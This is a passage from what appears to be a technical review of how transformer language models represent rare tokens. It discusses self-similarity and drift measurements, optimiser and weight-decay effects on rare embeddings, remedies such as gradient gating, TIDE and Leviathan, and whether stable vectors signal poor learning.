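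|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | .860 | .831 | 0.88–0.90 | 0.88–0.89 |
| Second | .736 | .633 | 0.80–0.83 | 0.77–0.78 |
| Semantic | .149 | .088 | 0.34–0.36 | 0.27–0.28 |
| Last | .064 | .051 | 0.22–0.24 | 0.20–0.21 |

On these estimates, both kinds of name start near their input embeddings and end up far from them. Split names move somewhat further in the later layers, as expected if the model has to combine their pieces, but the difference is smaller than in the raw scores. In GPT-2, the estimate for single-token names is only about 0.13 after the first layer, so nearly all the movement has happened by then. That layer is also the only place where rare names had the higher CKA scores, despite the division that lowers them. If the reconstruction is right, rare names stayed slightly closer to their embeddings there.

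For the other layers, the published figures can't separate drift from self-similarity. The corrected analysis doesn't help, because the input embedding cancels out of its formula, so it would probably show no correlation with frequency however much drift varied. Wolfe and Caliskan concluded from the CKA results that models overfit rare names. That conclusion is no longer supported, but the erratum isn't evidence of underfitting either.

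### How much context enters at each layer

A different approach is to examine the calculation inside a layer and measure how much of its output comes from other tokens. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, did this for the attention step and the addition and rescaling that follow it. They split each output vector exactly into a part that comes from the other tokens and a part that comes from the token itself, and defined the mixing ratio as

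r = ‖context part‖ / (‖context part‖ + ‖own part‖).

The average mixing ratio, which measures how much other tokens contribute to a token's output vector, is 18.8% in BERT-base and 16.2% in the RoBERTa model of the same size. Attention weights alone overstate the effect of context. BERT-base gives 97% of its attention to other tokens, but attention produces a small vector, which the layer adds to the token's own, much larger vector.

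The ratio tends to be higher for common words in the two largest BERT models and higher for rare words in the three smallest. A positive correlation in this table means that common words take in more context than rare ones.

| Model | Average mixing ratio | Rank correlation with frequency |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 14.9% | .71 |
| BERT-base | 18.8% | .54 |
| BERT-medium | 18.7% | .02 |
| BERT-small | 27.2% | −.19 |
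| BERT-mini | 26.4% | −.42 |
| BERT-tiny | 37.3% | −.24 |

The pattern across the six sizes closely matches Nagata and Tanaka-Ishii's results for how much a word's vectors vary. Their study measured the spread of the final vectors, while the other measured a step in the calculation, so the agreement is good evidence that common and rare words differ partly in how much context reaches them. The agreement also makes it unlikely that the reversal in small models is just a quirk of one measure.

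Kobayashi and colleagues repeated the test on 25 copies of BERT-base that differed only in their random seeds. The average correlation was .36, with a standard deviation of .10, so the .54 in the released model is on the high side. They calculated the correlations across tokens in running text, where a few very common words make up much of the sample. The result may therefore reflect the difference between *the* and *dog* more than the difference between *dog* and *axolotl*.

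The training task may explain this. In ordinary text, most tokens are neither blanked out nor replaced, and a masked model only has to reproduce them, so it makes sense for the model to preserve its input, as Kobayashi and colleagues point out. Context is often enough to recover *the* but rarely enough to recover *axolotl*, so preserving the rare word's own vector matters more. Kobayashi and colleagues also found that the blank marker, which doesn't stand for a particular word, takes in more context in the middle and deep layers (19% to 30%) than tokens do overall (15% to 20%). This explanation wouldn't apply to GPT-2 or Llama, which don't have to reproduce the current token.

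A token can drift far from its input embedding even when the mixing ratio is low, because the total drift depends on whether the updates from different layers point the same way. Suppose each of 12 layers mixes in 18.8% context at right angles to the input embedding and makes no other change. The final vector's cosine with the input embedding is 0.73 if each update is also at right angles to all the earlier ones, but 0.15 if all the updates point in the same direction. Updates that are the same in every sentence would increase drift without reducing self-similarity.

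The ratio also leaves out the feed-forward networks. *From Tokens to Words* found that these supply much of the representation of a split word, and *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* (2023) found that they change how much context different tokens contribute in BERT and GPT-2. Feed-forward networks may also explain why rare tokens in the masked model of Voita and colleagues could change a lot in the upper layers while taking in little context. The model may rebuild the identity of *axolotl*, for example, mostly in its feed-forward networks.

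### Recognising the token in deeper layers

Researchers have also tested whether they can still identify an input token from its vector in a deep layer. This test comes closer to measuring drift than PWCCA or CKA does, although a vector can move far from its input embedding and still be identifiable.

*On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) trained small networks to recover the input token from BERT's vectors. Tokens remained largely identifiable at every layer, but the networks were much worse at recovering neighbouring tokens. Voita and colleagues used a stricter test on 100 of the 5,000 most common words. They mixed 1,000 vectors of each word with 9,000 vectors of the ten words most similar to it, such as *are*, *was* and *were* for *is*, and checked how often a vector's nearest neighbours belonged to the same word. The results closely followed their estimates of how much information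 about the input token each layer keeps.

In *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations*, Conti, Astruc and colleagues (2025) compared the vector at *ashamed* with every entry in the embedding table, layer by layer, in a BERT model fine-tuned to classify film reviews. The closest entry was *ashamed* itself up to layer 9. In layer 10 it came second, behind a separator token, and by layer 11 it had dropped out of the top five. The fine-tuned model no longer had to predict masked tokens, which may be why the vector did not move back towards its input embedding in the top layers.

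In the last layer, the closest entry for a large share of the tokens in that review was the unrelated word *scenery*. This looks like anisotropy, since an embedding that lies in the layer's shared direction will be close to every vector. Conti and colleagues also report that rare words lead to larger shifts, but this describes the effect of replacing a word with its nearest neighbour in the embedding table rather than drift, and rare words tend to have more distant neighbours.

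*OrthoRank* (2025) reports similar results for five newer and larger models, all Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. A token's vector changes little between neighbouring layers, but the changes add up, so its vectors in distant layers look dissimilar. The first token is an exception, because its vector hardly changes after a certain layer. A study of drift that doesn't control for position could therefore attribute a word's small drift to the word itself when the cause is that it often comes first.

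*Model Internal Sleuthing* trained classifiers to identify a word's base form (*walk* for *walked*) from the word's vector at each layer. For English, a simple linear classifier was right 80% to 100% of the time in the early layers. Its accuracy fell with depth, most steeply in BERT-type models and least in decoders with more than 5 billion parameters. In the middle layers, classifiers given only the output of attention were right 20% to 40% of the time, compared with 60% to 90% for those given the full vector, which is the running sum of the embedding and every layer's output. Word identity therefore seems to survive mainly in that sum rather than in what attention adds to it.

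Rare words accounted for most of the classifiers' errors. This may be because rare words lose their identity sooner, but a classifier also has fewer examples of a rare word to learn from, so it would make more mistakes on it even if its vectors were perfectly stable. Zhou and colleagues found the reverse pattern with BERT, where classifiers trained on one example of every word made fewer errors on the rare ones. The number of training examples probably explains much of the difference between the two results.

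*The Geometry of Inference in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) separates token identity from context in six decoders by comparing, for each of 50 frequent tokens, 40 contexts that end in that token. Even in the first layer measured, a vector is on average more similar to its own endpoint than to the endpoints of other contexts with the same last token. This remains true after removing the direction of the token's input embedding, so the vector already carries some context at that layer. Because the study covers only frequent tokens, it can't show whether rare ones begin to diverge as early.

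### Features that respond to a single token

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite a layer's vectors as sums of a few features from a large dictionary. Some of these features respond to just one word and its variants. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched for such features among 3.9 million from six models.

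They found 364 single-token features in the smallest GPT-2, 91% of them in layer 0, which represents tokens before attention has mixed them much. About 87% of the features in layer 0 have no close match in layer 1, compared with 16% between layers 1 and 2. This fits the estimate from the withdrawn CKA scores that GPT-2's first layer moves the representations of names almost all the way from their input embeddings. But single-token features persist across layers more than other features do, and deleting one usually makes the model less likely to predict the corresponding token.

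These features disproportionately represent words of middling frequency. Tokens ranked between 1,000 and 10,000 account for 66.5% of them, against a baseline of 26.7%. The model may still represent rarer tokens clearly even if few features correspond to them, since the autoencoder also learns from examples, and a feature for a token it hardly ever sees would do little to improve its reconstructions. The results also depend heavily on the method. Cho and colleagues found single-token features 46 times as often in a Gemma model as in a Llama model of similar size, but the two models' autoencoders came from different developers. The features are therefore better evidence about where common words keep their identity than about what happens to rare ones.

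*How is BERT surprised?* (2021) fitted a bell-shaped distribution to the token vectors at each layer of three models. In the lower layers, common tokens lay near the centre and rare ones at the edge. This pattern weakened with depth, and in XLNet it eventually disappeared. This suggests that rare tokens move from their starting positions, though the pattern could also weaken if common tokens spread outwards.

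A direct test of drift would not be difficult. Researchers could put rare and common single-token words into the same sentences, subtract the mean from both the contextualised vectors and the embedding table, and record at each layer how highly a word's own embedding ranks among the table entries nearest to its contextualised vector. They should leave out the top layers of autoregressive models, where the vector is turning into a prediction of the next word. Studies comparing rare and common words have used other measures, and studies tracking individual tokens back to the embedding table have not sorted them by frequency.

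## Theory and training experiments: what few exposures do to a token

The vectors of rare words may be stable because the model was trained on too few examples of them. If so, the cause should lie in how training updates their embeddings. Training processes the text in batches. After each batch, it computes the gradient, which measures how each number in the model affects the loss, and moves each number a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

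Suppose *axolotl* is a single token. Its input embedding affects the loss only if *axolotl* appears in the batch, so in all other batches its gradient is zero. Its output vector, which the model uses to score it as a prediction, gets a gradient at every position, because the model always gives *axolotl* some probability p. If h is the final vector at a position, the gradient is

(p − 1)h if *axolotl* is the correct token, and ph if it is not.

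Training moves against the gradient, so the output vector moves towards h with strength 1 − p when *axolotl* is the correct token, and away from h with strength p when it is not.

Early in training, the pushes on a rare token far outweigh the pulls. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens initially gives each one a probability of about 1/50,000. Over ten million positions, a token that occurs once gets one pull with a strength of nearly 1, and pushes with a total strength of 200. A token that makes up 1% of the text gets about the same total push but 100,000 pulls. The pushes on the rare token weaken as its probability falls, but by then its output vector has moved away from the typical h.

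### How many updates a rare token gets

Jaiswal and colleagues derive a limit on how much gradient an input embedding receives. Let f be the token's share of the training text and n the number of tokens in a batch. The chance that a batch contains the token is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ, which is at most fn. If the squared length of the gradient is at most G² when the token appears, and zero when it doesn't, the expected total over τ steps is at most

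τ × f × n × G².

Since τn is the length of the training text in tokens, this is the expected number of occurrences times G².

Their example uses token frequencies from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with about 120 million tokens, and a training run of 200 billion tokens. A token that occurs once in WikiText-103 can expect about 1,660 updates. They give 1.66 billion updates for the most common tokens, but that is the number of occurrences. With their batches of 16,384 tokens, the run has only about 12.2 million steps, and each step updates an embedding at most once. The most common tokens would therefore get about 7,400 times as many updates as the rare token, rather than a million times as many. With batches of four million tokens, they would get about 30 times as many. The training data would still contain a million times as many examples of the common token, but each update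 would average many of them.

A similar slip affects their estimate that the rarest token accumulates at most a hundred-thousandth of the common token's gradient signal. The calculation depends on the chance that a batch contains the common token, which they correctly put at about 1, but their final figure relies on an approximation that would make this chance 136. With the correct value, the limit is about 1/700.

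The frequencies are also only a rough guide, because the model was trained on web text and barely half of the 128,256 tokens in its vocabulary occur in WikiText-103.

Rare tokens seem to take longer to learn. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, tracked the loss on individual tokens in models with up to 6 billion parameters. The loss on a token in a particular context usually stays flat for a while, drops quickly and then flattens again. On average, this drop comes later for rarer tokens. It also comes later for tokens the model can predict only from a long stretch of text, so the delay may partly reflect how hard rare tokens are to predict.

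### Adam, weight decay and shared tables

The limit assumes plain gradient descent, in which a small gradient means a small step. Most language models are trained with Adam or a variant of it, which divides each gradient by a running average of its recent size. An embedding with small or infrequent gradients can therefore move much further than the limit implies.

Jaiswal and colleagues trained their own models with Adam. With their settings, one isolated appearance of a token can move each entry of its input embedding by about 5.8 times the learning rate, however small the gradient. Less than a tenth of this movement happens immediately, and the rest follows over the next few dozen steps because Adam averages past gradients. An embedding that gets a gradient at every step moves by about the learning rate per step if the gradients agree, and by less if they don't. Adam therefore moves the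 embeddings of rare tokens further per appearance, but the model still has few examples of those tokens to learn from.

In the output layer, Adam can put rare tokens at a disadvantage. Kar (2026), in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*, points out that the running average is largest just after a rare token appears, so Adam shrinks the pull. During the long gap that follows, the average decays and Adam magnifies the pushes. Under plain gradient descent, the two balance when the token's average predicted probability p̄ equals its frequency f. For a version of Adam without momentum, and a token that appears at long, regular intervals, Kar shows that they balance at

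p̄ / f = κ / (2(e^(κ/2) − 1)), with κ = (1 − β₂) / (fn).

Here β₂ sets how slowly the running average decays. The model assigns the token a probability about 77% of its true frequency at κ = 1, but only 3% at κ = 10. Reducing the learning rate doesn't help, and the shortfall at high κ is even larger when the token appears at random.

Kar also trained a small language model on artificial text. When trained using Adam with β₂ at 0.95, the model typically predicted the rare tokens at about 7% of their true frequency, compared with 94% at 0.999. This underestimation is unlikely to matter much in large training runs, because κ falls as batches grow. For the rarest token in the example above, κ would be about 370 with batches of 16,384 tokens but 1.5 with batches of four million.

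The optimiser also affects vectors inside the network. Jha and Reagen (2026), in *Same Architecture, Different Capacity*, compared AdamW, the usual variant of Adam, with a newer optimiser called Muon. They measured how many directions the vectors in the feed-forward layers effectively use. For the rarest tokens, which together make up a third of the text, doubling the width of these layers multiplied the number of directions by about 1.4 with AdamW and by 2 with Muon. AdamW did even worse on tokens of medium frequency, so the problem isn't specific to rare tokens. The measure also pools many different tokens, so it can't show whether any one token's vectors vary more from sentence to sentence.

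Weight decay also puts rare tokens at a disadvantage. It shrinks a token's input embedding slightly at every step, and nothing offsets this between the token's appearances. If the decay applied to embeddings in the usual way, the rarest would lose about 7% of their length in each gap, given the decay and peak learning rate that Jaiswal and colleagues used and batches of 16,384 tokens. *The Fair Language Model Paradox* (2024) reports experiments that each trained one model with different amounts of decay, including one that trained a 270-million-parameter Apple model on film reviews. More decay substantially raised the loss on rare tokens but hardly changed it on common ones. Common tokens dominate the average loss, so it shows little of this effect.

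Many models use a single table for input embeddings and output vectors, which is called tying. In a tied model, a rare token's input embedding gets a gradient at every step, so the limit no longer applies. But most of this extra gradient pushes the embedding away from contexts where the token does not belong, which provides little information about what the token means.

### Representation degeneration

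Those pushes can distort the whole embedding table. In 2019, Gao and colleagues described how the embeddings in trained language models crowd into a narrow cone, which they called the representation degeneration problem. If the final vectors h share a component, the pushes do too, so rare tokens all move the same way.

Yu, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens*, tested whether rare tokens start this process. They trained a six-layer autoregressive model on WikiText-103 and treated the least frequent 20% of its vocabulary as rare. The rare embeddings moved away from the rest first, and the others followed. When the researchers froze the rare embeddings at their random starting values, isotropy across the embedding table rose from 0.29 to 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. Perplexity improved slightly on frequent tokens, from 16.58 to 16.48, but worsened on rare tokens,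 from 814 to 3,018. When they unfroze the rare embeddings partway through training, the isotropy of the rare group dropped steeply, and that of the frequent group fell after it.

They then separated the pushes on rare tokens by which token was correct at each position. Blocking only the pushes from positions where another rare token was correct left isotropy at 0.32. The pushes from all other positions caused most of the damage, and perplexity on rare tokens was almost ten times as high with them as without them.

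Their remedy, adaptive gradient gating, multiplies these harmful pushes by a number close to zero, and the number is smaller for tokens that have appeared less often recently. They tested it by training a GPT-2 medium model from scratch.

| | Standard training | With gating |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, frequent tokens | 13.30 | 13.35 |
| Perplexity, medium tokens | 146.47 | 146.44 |
| Perplexity, rare tokens | 438.67 | 75.39 |
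| Different rare tokens predicted | 91 | 345 |
| Isotropy of the embeddings | 0.377 | 0.813 |

Part of the improvement on rare tokens is automatic. The pushes train the model not to predict a token where it doesn't belong, so weakening them raises the token's probability everywhere, including the few places where it is correct. The gated model predicted 345 different rare tokens, more than the 300 in the human-written text. But its embeddings agreed better with human ratings of word similarity on all four test sets. The smallest gain, from 32 to 36, was on the set designed around rare words, so gating may have improved the embeddings of common words more than those of rare ones.

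This is good evidence that rare tokens cause much of the anisotropy in the embedding table. It is weaker evidence about contextualised vectors, which Godey and colleagues found to be anisotropic even in character-level models. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (2025) instead identifies Adam as the root cause of the embedding table's anisotropy. Adam divides each update by the square root of a running average of squared gradients. That average is roughly proportional to a token's frequency, so if one token is 10,000 times rarer than another, Adam enlarges its updates about 100 times as much. In plain gradient descent, the updates to all the output vectors add up to zero at each step, so the vectors' average doesn't change. Adam's unequal scaling makes the average drift, and the paper proposes using the same scaling for the whole vocabulary to prevent this. The two explanations are compatible,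 because the pushes that Yu and colleagues identified are among the updates that Adam enlarges.

Kar shows that this drift does not affect a model's predictions if the output table is separate from the input table and has no weight decay. In a tied model, the drift also gives the input embeddings a shared component, which could raise the raw self-similarity of rare tokens if they acquire more of that component than common tokens do.

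### Whether rare embeddings are longer or shorter

Under-training could also affect self-similarity by changing the length of a token's input embedding. In the earlier example of a single-token name, the embedding was as long as the update from the surrounding words, and self-similarity was 0.50. If the embedding were twice as long, self-similarity would be 0.80. Rare words would therefore be more stable the longer their embeddings were after training.

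Findings conflict on how embedding length varies with token frequency. In a Llama-type model with a billion parameters, Jaiswal and colleagues found that average length rises steadily from the rarest tokens to the most common. Embeddings of rare tokens shrank during training, while those of common tokens grew. However, Bernas and colleagues cite Liang and colleagues (2021) and Oyama and colleagues (2023) for the opposite pattern.

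Their own finding that rare embeddings move more between training checkpoints doesn't settle the matter, because an embedding of any length could move this way. The trend is also much weaker in the two EuroBERT models (correlations with log frequency of about −0.2 and 0.1) than in the Pythia and SmolLM2 models (about −0.5).

Differences in training probably explain the conflict. Jaiswal and colleagues used weight decay, which shortens embeddings between a token's appearances. In a tied model, repeated pushes in a common direction can lengthen embeddings. BERT is tied, and *How is BERT surprised?* found rare tokens at the edge of the cloud in the lower layers of the models it studied. The starting length also matters, because an embedding that training barely changes stays close to it. An experiment that varied tying, decay and starting length separately could test this explanation.

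Embedding length is unlikely to explain the stability of rare words in BERT, because BERT rescales each token's vector before the first layer, which removes most of the differences in length. Length could matter more in GPT-2, which has no such step. In a model like the one Jaiswal and colleagues trained, shorter embeddings should make rare words less stable, unless the updates from context are also smaller for those words.

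### Two ways to help rare tokens

If models handle rare tokens poorly because those tokens provide too little training signal, a model that uses the signal better should improve most on them. Jaiswal and colleagues propose TIDE, a design that keeps the ordinary embedding table and adds several others. At each layer, a small router uses the token's current vector to assign a weight to each extra table and to an option that contributes nothing. The layer then looks up the token in the extra tables and adds the weighted sum of the resulting vectors to its output.

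With eight extra tables and 200 billion training tokens, TIDE reduced the loss by 0.704 nats on the rarest tenth of tokens, which roughly halves their perplexity, and by 0.068 nats on the most common tenth. Jaiswal and colleagues attribute this pattern to a larger total gradient, since each appearance of a token now trains eight more vectors. But each of those vectors still gets no more updates than a single embedding would. The extra tables also add about 2.1 billion parameters to a model with around one billion, and the standard model it was compared with lacks them, so some of the gain may come from size alone.

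*Leviathan* (Batley and Saha, 2026) instead makes the input table much smaller. It writes each token's position in the vocabulary as a three-digit number in base 59, looks up a vector for each digit, adds the three vectors and passes the sum through a learned function. About 3,400 tokens share each digit's vector, so training on any token that shares a digit with a rare token also changes the rare token's embedding. The output table is separate. Batley and Saha compared Leviathan with tied models of almost the same total size. The table shows how much lower Leviathan's loss was, in nats.

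| Occurrences in a sample of 100 million tokens | 400 million parameters | 1.2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | 0.68 | 1.65 |
| 10–99 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 100–999 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 1,000–9,999 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 10,000–99,999 | 0.007 | 0.028 |

The tokens in the first row are more common than they look, because they were counted in only a small part of the training text. Over the full run, the 400-million-parameter model would have trained on them roughly 80 to 760 times, and the larger model roughly 240 to 2,200 times. Each model was trained only once, but the trend is consistent. Batley and Saha used no weight decay, so weight decay can't be why the standard models do badly on rare tokens.

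Leviathan both shares input parameters and separates the two tables. Separation alone doesn't explain its lower overall loss. At 400 million parameters, Leviathan's final loss was 2.724, compared with 2.784 for the tied model and 2.801 for a larger model with two ordinary tables. But Batley and Saha break down results by token frequency only for Leviathan and the tied model, so separation could still account for some of the gain on rare tokens.

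Both results are hard to use as an explanation of self-similarity for a more basic reason. The gains mostly show that the models predict rare tokens better, while self-similarity depends on the vector a model builds after reading one. A breakdown of loss by frequency normally groups positions by the token the model has to predict. In an autoregressive model, the input embedding of *axolotl* plays no part in predicting the word the first time it appears in a text, though a better embedding can help later, for instance when the model has to repeat the word.

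### Contextual collapse

Jaiswal and colleagues also put pairs of tokens such as *ibuprofen* and *acetaminophen*, or *1847* and *1849*, into the same template sentences and measured the distance between the two vectors at each layer. The distance stayed close to zero through most of the model and grew only in the last few layers. They call this contextual collapse and argue that the sentence gives the model little to tell the tokens apart. If context can outweigh a token's identity like this, the token's vectors should vary a lot from sentence to sentence, which seems to contradict the idea that rare tokens resist context.

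That doesn't follow, because two tokens with similar meanings can also have similar vectors. Suppose each vector is the sum of a part common to all painkillers, a part specific to the drug and a part from the sentence, at right angles to one another. The table gives the squared lengths of these parts and the resulting cosines.

| | Common part | Specific part | Sentence part | Two drugs, same sentence | One drug, two sentences |
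|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar meanings | 8 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Context swamps identity | 0 | 1 | 9 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The two drugs look equally collapsed in both rows, but self-similarity is high in the first row and very low in the second. Jaiswal and colleagues measured only the similarity between different tokens. The examples also include the very common words *their* and *there*, so the experiment isn't specifically about rare tokens.

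The distances are also hard to interpret because vectors in models of this type tend to grow longer with depth, so even unrelated tokens could be close together in the early layers and far apart in the last ones. Comparing each distance with the distance between two random tokens at the same layer would account for this.

Jaiswal and colleagues support their argument with a proof about feed-forward networks. If two inputs are a distance δ apart, and the network can increase distances by a factor of at most L, its outputs are at most Lδ apart. If the correct outputs are C apart, the network's error must be at least (C − Lδ)/2 for one of the inputs. With δ = 1, L = 2 and C = 10, for example, the error is at least 4. The proof is sound, but it doesn't support their claim that later layers can never recover a distinction that has been lost. In their own experiment, the vectors move apart again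 near the top. The sentences differ in only one token, so some difference between the vectors must have survived the middle layers.

TIDE increased the distances in all three categories, mainly from the middle layers upwards and most clearly for numbers. Because TIDE adds a token-specific vector at every layer, one would expect this increase whether or not the standard model had lost any information.

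### From better embeddings to self-similarity

The tests of TIDE, Leviathan and gradient gating show that changing a model's design or its gradients can improve its predictions of rare tokens, or make its embedding table more isotropic. The tests did not measure self-similarity before and after the change, so it remains unknown whether the vectors of rare words then vary more from sentence to sentence.

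TIDE may well have the opposite effect. In its last layer, the router gives the extra tables 47% of the weight for the rarest tenth of tokens and 11% for the most common tenth. These tables contain the same vectors for a token in every sentence, and only the weights depend on context. Adding more from them should usually make a rare word's vectors more similar across contexts, even as the model's predictions improve. If so, a remedy for under-training would increase the similarity that some researchers interpret as a sign of under-training.

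Gradient gating would make a cleaner comparison because it keeps the model's design and training text the same. But gating also removes some of the shared component from the embeddings, which could lower raw self-similarity by itself. Standardising the vectors in both models before comparing them would reduce this problem.

Even then, rare and common words would differ in how varied their contexts are. To isolate the effect of the number of exposures, researchers could give *dog* two vocabulary entries and choose between them at random throughout the training text, using one 99% of the time and the other 1%. Both entries would have the same meaning and, on average, the same mix of contexts. If the rarer entry's vectors varied less across the same test sentences, it would have to be because the model had seen fewer examples of it.

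## Whether self-similarity shows how well a model has learned a word

Even if an experiment proved that fewer exposures make a word's vectors more stable, it wouldn't follow that the model had learned the word badly. *Colitis* has one meaning, and a model that understands it perfectly has little reason to represent it differently in each sentence. Wolfe and Caliskan nevertheless treat stability as a sign of poor learning. Their argument has three premises:

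1. A word that takes in information from its context generalises well to new contexts, and a word that doesn't generalises poorly.
2. Rare names take in less information from their context, as their higher self-similarity shows.
3. If a name's vector is stable but far from its input embedding, the model has overfitted the name to the few contexts it saw in training. If the vector is stable and close to the input embedding, the model has underfitted the name.

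They introduce the argument with a comparison to human perception, citing brain-imaging research in which people were more aware of variation among faces of their own race than among other faces. Someone who can't tell two faces apart is missing a difference that exists, but it is less clear how much a name's vector should change between two sentences about different people called Taylor.

Overfitting normally means that a model does well on its training examples and worse on new ones, while underfitting means that it does badly on both. These are claims about accuracy, which Wolfe and Caliskan did not measure. They tested whether the names had pleasant or gendered associations, but not whether the models understood sentences containing them. High self-similarity is compatible with at least three states of knowledge:

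| What the model has learned | Self-similarity | Accuracy in training contexts | Accuracy in new contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word's one meaning | High | High | High |
| Only the contexts it saw | High | High | Low |
| Almost nothing about the word | High | Low | Low |

### Context and generalisation

It is plausible that a model that has learned an ambiguous word well will give it different vectors in different contexts. A model that gives *bank* the same vector in sentences about rivers and loans has not distinguished the word's two meanings. But how much a word's vector should change depends on how much the context adds to what the word already conveys. The highly variable vectors of *the* don't mean that a model has learned *the* better than *colitis*.

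Learning more about a word can even raise its self-similarity. Suppose the vector of *kumquat* has a fixed part and a context part at right angles to each other, each with a squared length of 1. Its self-similarity is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.50. The model then learns that a kumquat is a fruit. This is true in every sentence, so one of the model's layers adds the information as a further fixed part with a squared length of 2, and self-similarity rises to 3/4 = 0.75. Learning a second sense would usually lower it, because the model would add different information in different sentences.

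Names suit the premise better than most words, because there is no obvious reason for a model to treat *Taylor* and *Latisha* differently in a sentence such as *I saw Taylor last week*. But the vector of a name with several uses, such as *Jordan*, may need to change more in context to represent a person than the vector of a rarer name with only one use.

In some small BERT models, rare words vary more than common ones. This is another problem for the first premise, because the premise implies that these models should generalise better to rare words than BERT-large does, which seems unlikely.

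The second premise rests on measurements that splitting and anisotropy may have inflated.

### What drift can show

Wolfe and Caliskan's diagnosis of overfitting relies on a drift result produced by faulty code, but the third premise would be doubtful even if the measurement were sound. A model that knows a word well may have to move its vector far from the input embedding, as with the final *l* of *axolotl*. If the early layers assemble the word correctly, the vector is then stable, and the third premise would classify it as overfitted.

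A vector that stays near its input embedding is not necessarily underfitted. Word2Vec's fixed vectors carry a good deal of meaning without any contextualisation. *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models* (2025) raises the possibility that transformers' input embeddings are also rich in meaning, which the contextualised vectors then retain. A vector that stayed close to such an embedding would preserve that meaning.

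The diagnosis also depends on the layer. The withdrawn scores suggest that names in BERT start near their input embeddings and end up far from them. If so, the same stable name would look underfitted in the first layer and overfitted in the last, even though how well the model has learned it does not change between layers.

### Comparison with human judgements

Zhou and colleagues found that BERT's vectors match human judgements of meaning less well for common words than for rare ones. If more variation meant better learning, the match should be best for common words. They used Word-in-Context, a dataset of 5,428 pairs of sentences that share a word. Experts had labelled each pair by whether the word has the same meaning in both sentences. For example, *avoid* is labelled as having the same meaning in avoiding gamblers and avoiding a ball, while *carry* is labelled as having different meanings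 in carrying camping gear and sound carrying over water.

For each pair, Zhou and colleagues computed the cosine between the word's two BERT vectors, averaged over the last four layers. They counted the meanings as the same if the cosine was above 0.8, the cutoff that worked best on the training pairs. The results matched the experts' judgments on 66% of the pairs in a separate set. They then sorted the pairs into ten equal groups by the word's frequency. In the most frequent group, people judged 54% of the pairs to have the same meaning, but only 25% had a cosine above 0.8. The cutoff was therefore wrong on at least 29% of the pairs in that group, including more than half of those that people judged to have the same meaning.

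Much of the variation in common words' vectors therefore does not correspond to differences in meaning that people recognise. This counts against treating variation as understanding, but it doesn't show that BERT knows common words badly. The cutoff is the same for every word, but cosines fall as frequency rises, both for pairs with the same meaning and for those with different meanings. At the rate Zhou and colleagues report, a cutoff of 0.8 for a word with 1,000 occurrences would correspond to about 0.7 for a word with a million. BERT's vectors could therefore distinguish a common word's meanings even where a single cutoff does not.

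Correcting for frequency may not help much, though. Zhou and colleagues used a second dataset, in which people rated the similarity of two words in context from 1 to 10. The cosine alone explained 44.3% of the variance in these ratings, and adding frequency raised this to only 44.6%.

The opposite error occurs with rarer words. Garí Soler and colleagues' classifier missed most of the differences in meaning between uses of words that the tokenizer had split. When a word's representations vary too little between uses, they hide such differences, which supports a limited form of Wolfe and Caliskan's concern. But this error affects words that have several meanings, and splitting seems to cause much of it.

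Zhou and colleagues also measured how much the vectors of each Word-in-Context word vary, using the radius of the sphere that encloses them. This radius has a correlation of 0.69 with log frequency and explains 17% of the variance in the cosines between paired sentences. However, they compared the cutoff with human judgements by frequency, not by radius, so the comparison doesn't show whether BERT makes more errors on stable words than on variable words of the same frequency.

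### What BERT knew about rare words

Other researchers have tested what models can do with rare words, but they did not measure self-similarity for the same words. Their results therefore show whether models have learned rare words poorly, but not whether stable vectors are a sign of poor learning.

An early example is the set of fill-in-the-blank questions in *Rare Words* (Schick and Schütze, 2019). To complete *A lime is a ___*, BERT's top answers were *lime*, *lemon* and *fruit*. For *kumquat* they were *noun*, *horse* and *dog*. The questions cover opposites, categories (a lingonberry is a fruit) and related items (a samosa is like a pizza or a sandwich). The score is 1 if the highest-ranked correct answer comes first, 1/2 if it comes second and so on, averaged over all the words. Schick and Schütze counted how often each word occurs in a Wikipedia collection of just under a billion words.

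| Question type | Under 10 occurrences | 10 to 99 | 100 or more | Under 10, with new embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposites | 0.149 | 0.089 | 0.390 | 0.449 |
| Categories | 0.276 | 0.327 | 0.416 | 0.300 |
| Related items | 0.147 | 0.177 | 0.294 | 0.213 |

These scores are for the smaller of the two original BERT models. The last column gives the scores after Schick replaced the input embeddings of rare words with ones that a separate program produced from each word's spelling and from sentences containing it. BERT's own layers stayed the same. The scores rose for all three types of question, so part of the problem lay in the input embeddings. Some of it came from the way BERT splits words. It divides *unicycle* into *un*, *ic*, *y* and *cycle*, which hides the prefix *uni*. *Salsify*, a root vegetable, has no meaningful parts, but the new embedding still changed BERT's top answers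 for it from *cocktail* and *toilet* to *shrub* and *flower*.

The program learned from less than a third as much text as BERT did, and BERT's training text included a larger version of Wikipedia, so the information was probably available to BERT, which failed to retain it. That looks more like underfitting than overfitting, although Schick did not check whether BERT did better on sentences from its training text. The gains are largest for opposites, which include words such as *unaccessible* whose spelling almost reveals the answer, and small for categories.

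Many of these words would have appeared in BERT's training data a few dozen times at most. *LongTail-Swap* (2025) tests more recent small models with known training sets of 10 million or 100 million words. Each question is a pair of sentences, only one of which uses a rare word acceptably, and a model answers correctly if it gives that sentence the higher average log probability. The 16 models tested did poorly on rare words, and performance varied much more between designs on rare words than on common ones. How well a model learns a rare word therefore depends on its design as well as on the number of exposures. Even if self-similarity were related to learning within each model, it would be hard to justify using the same threshold for models of different designs.

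### Grammar with rare words

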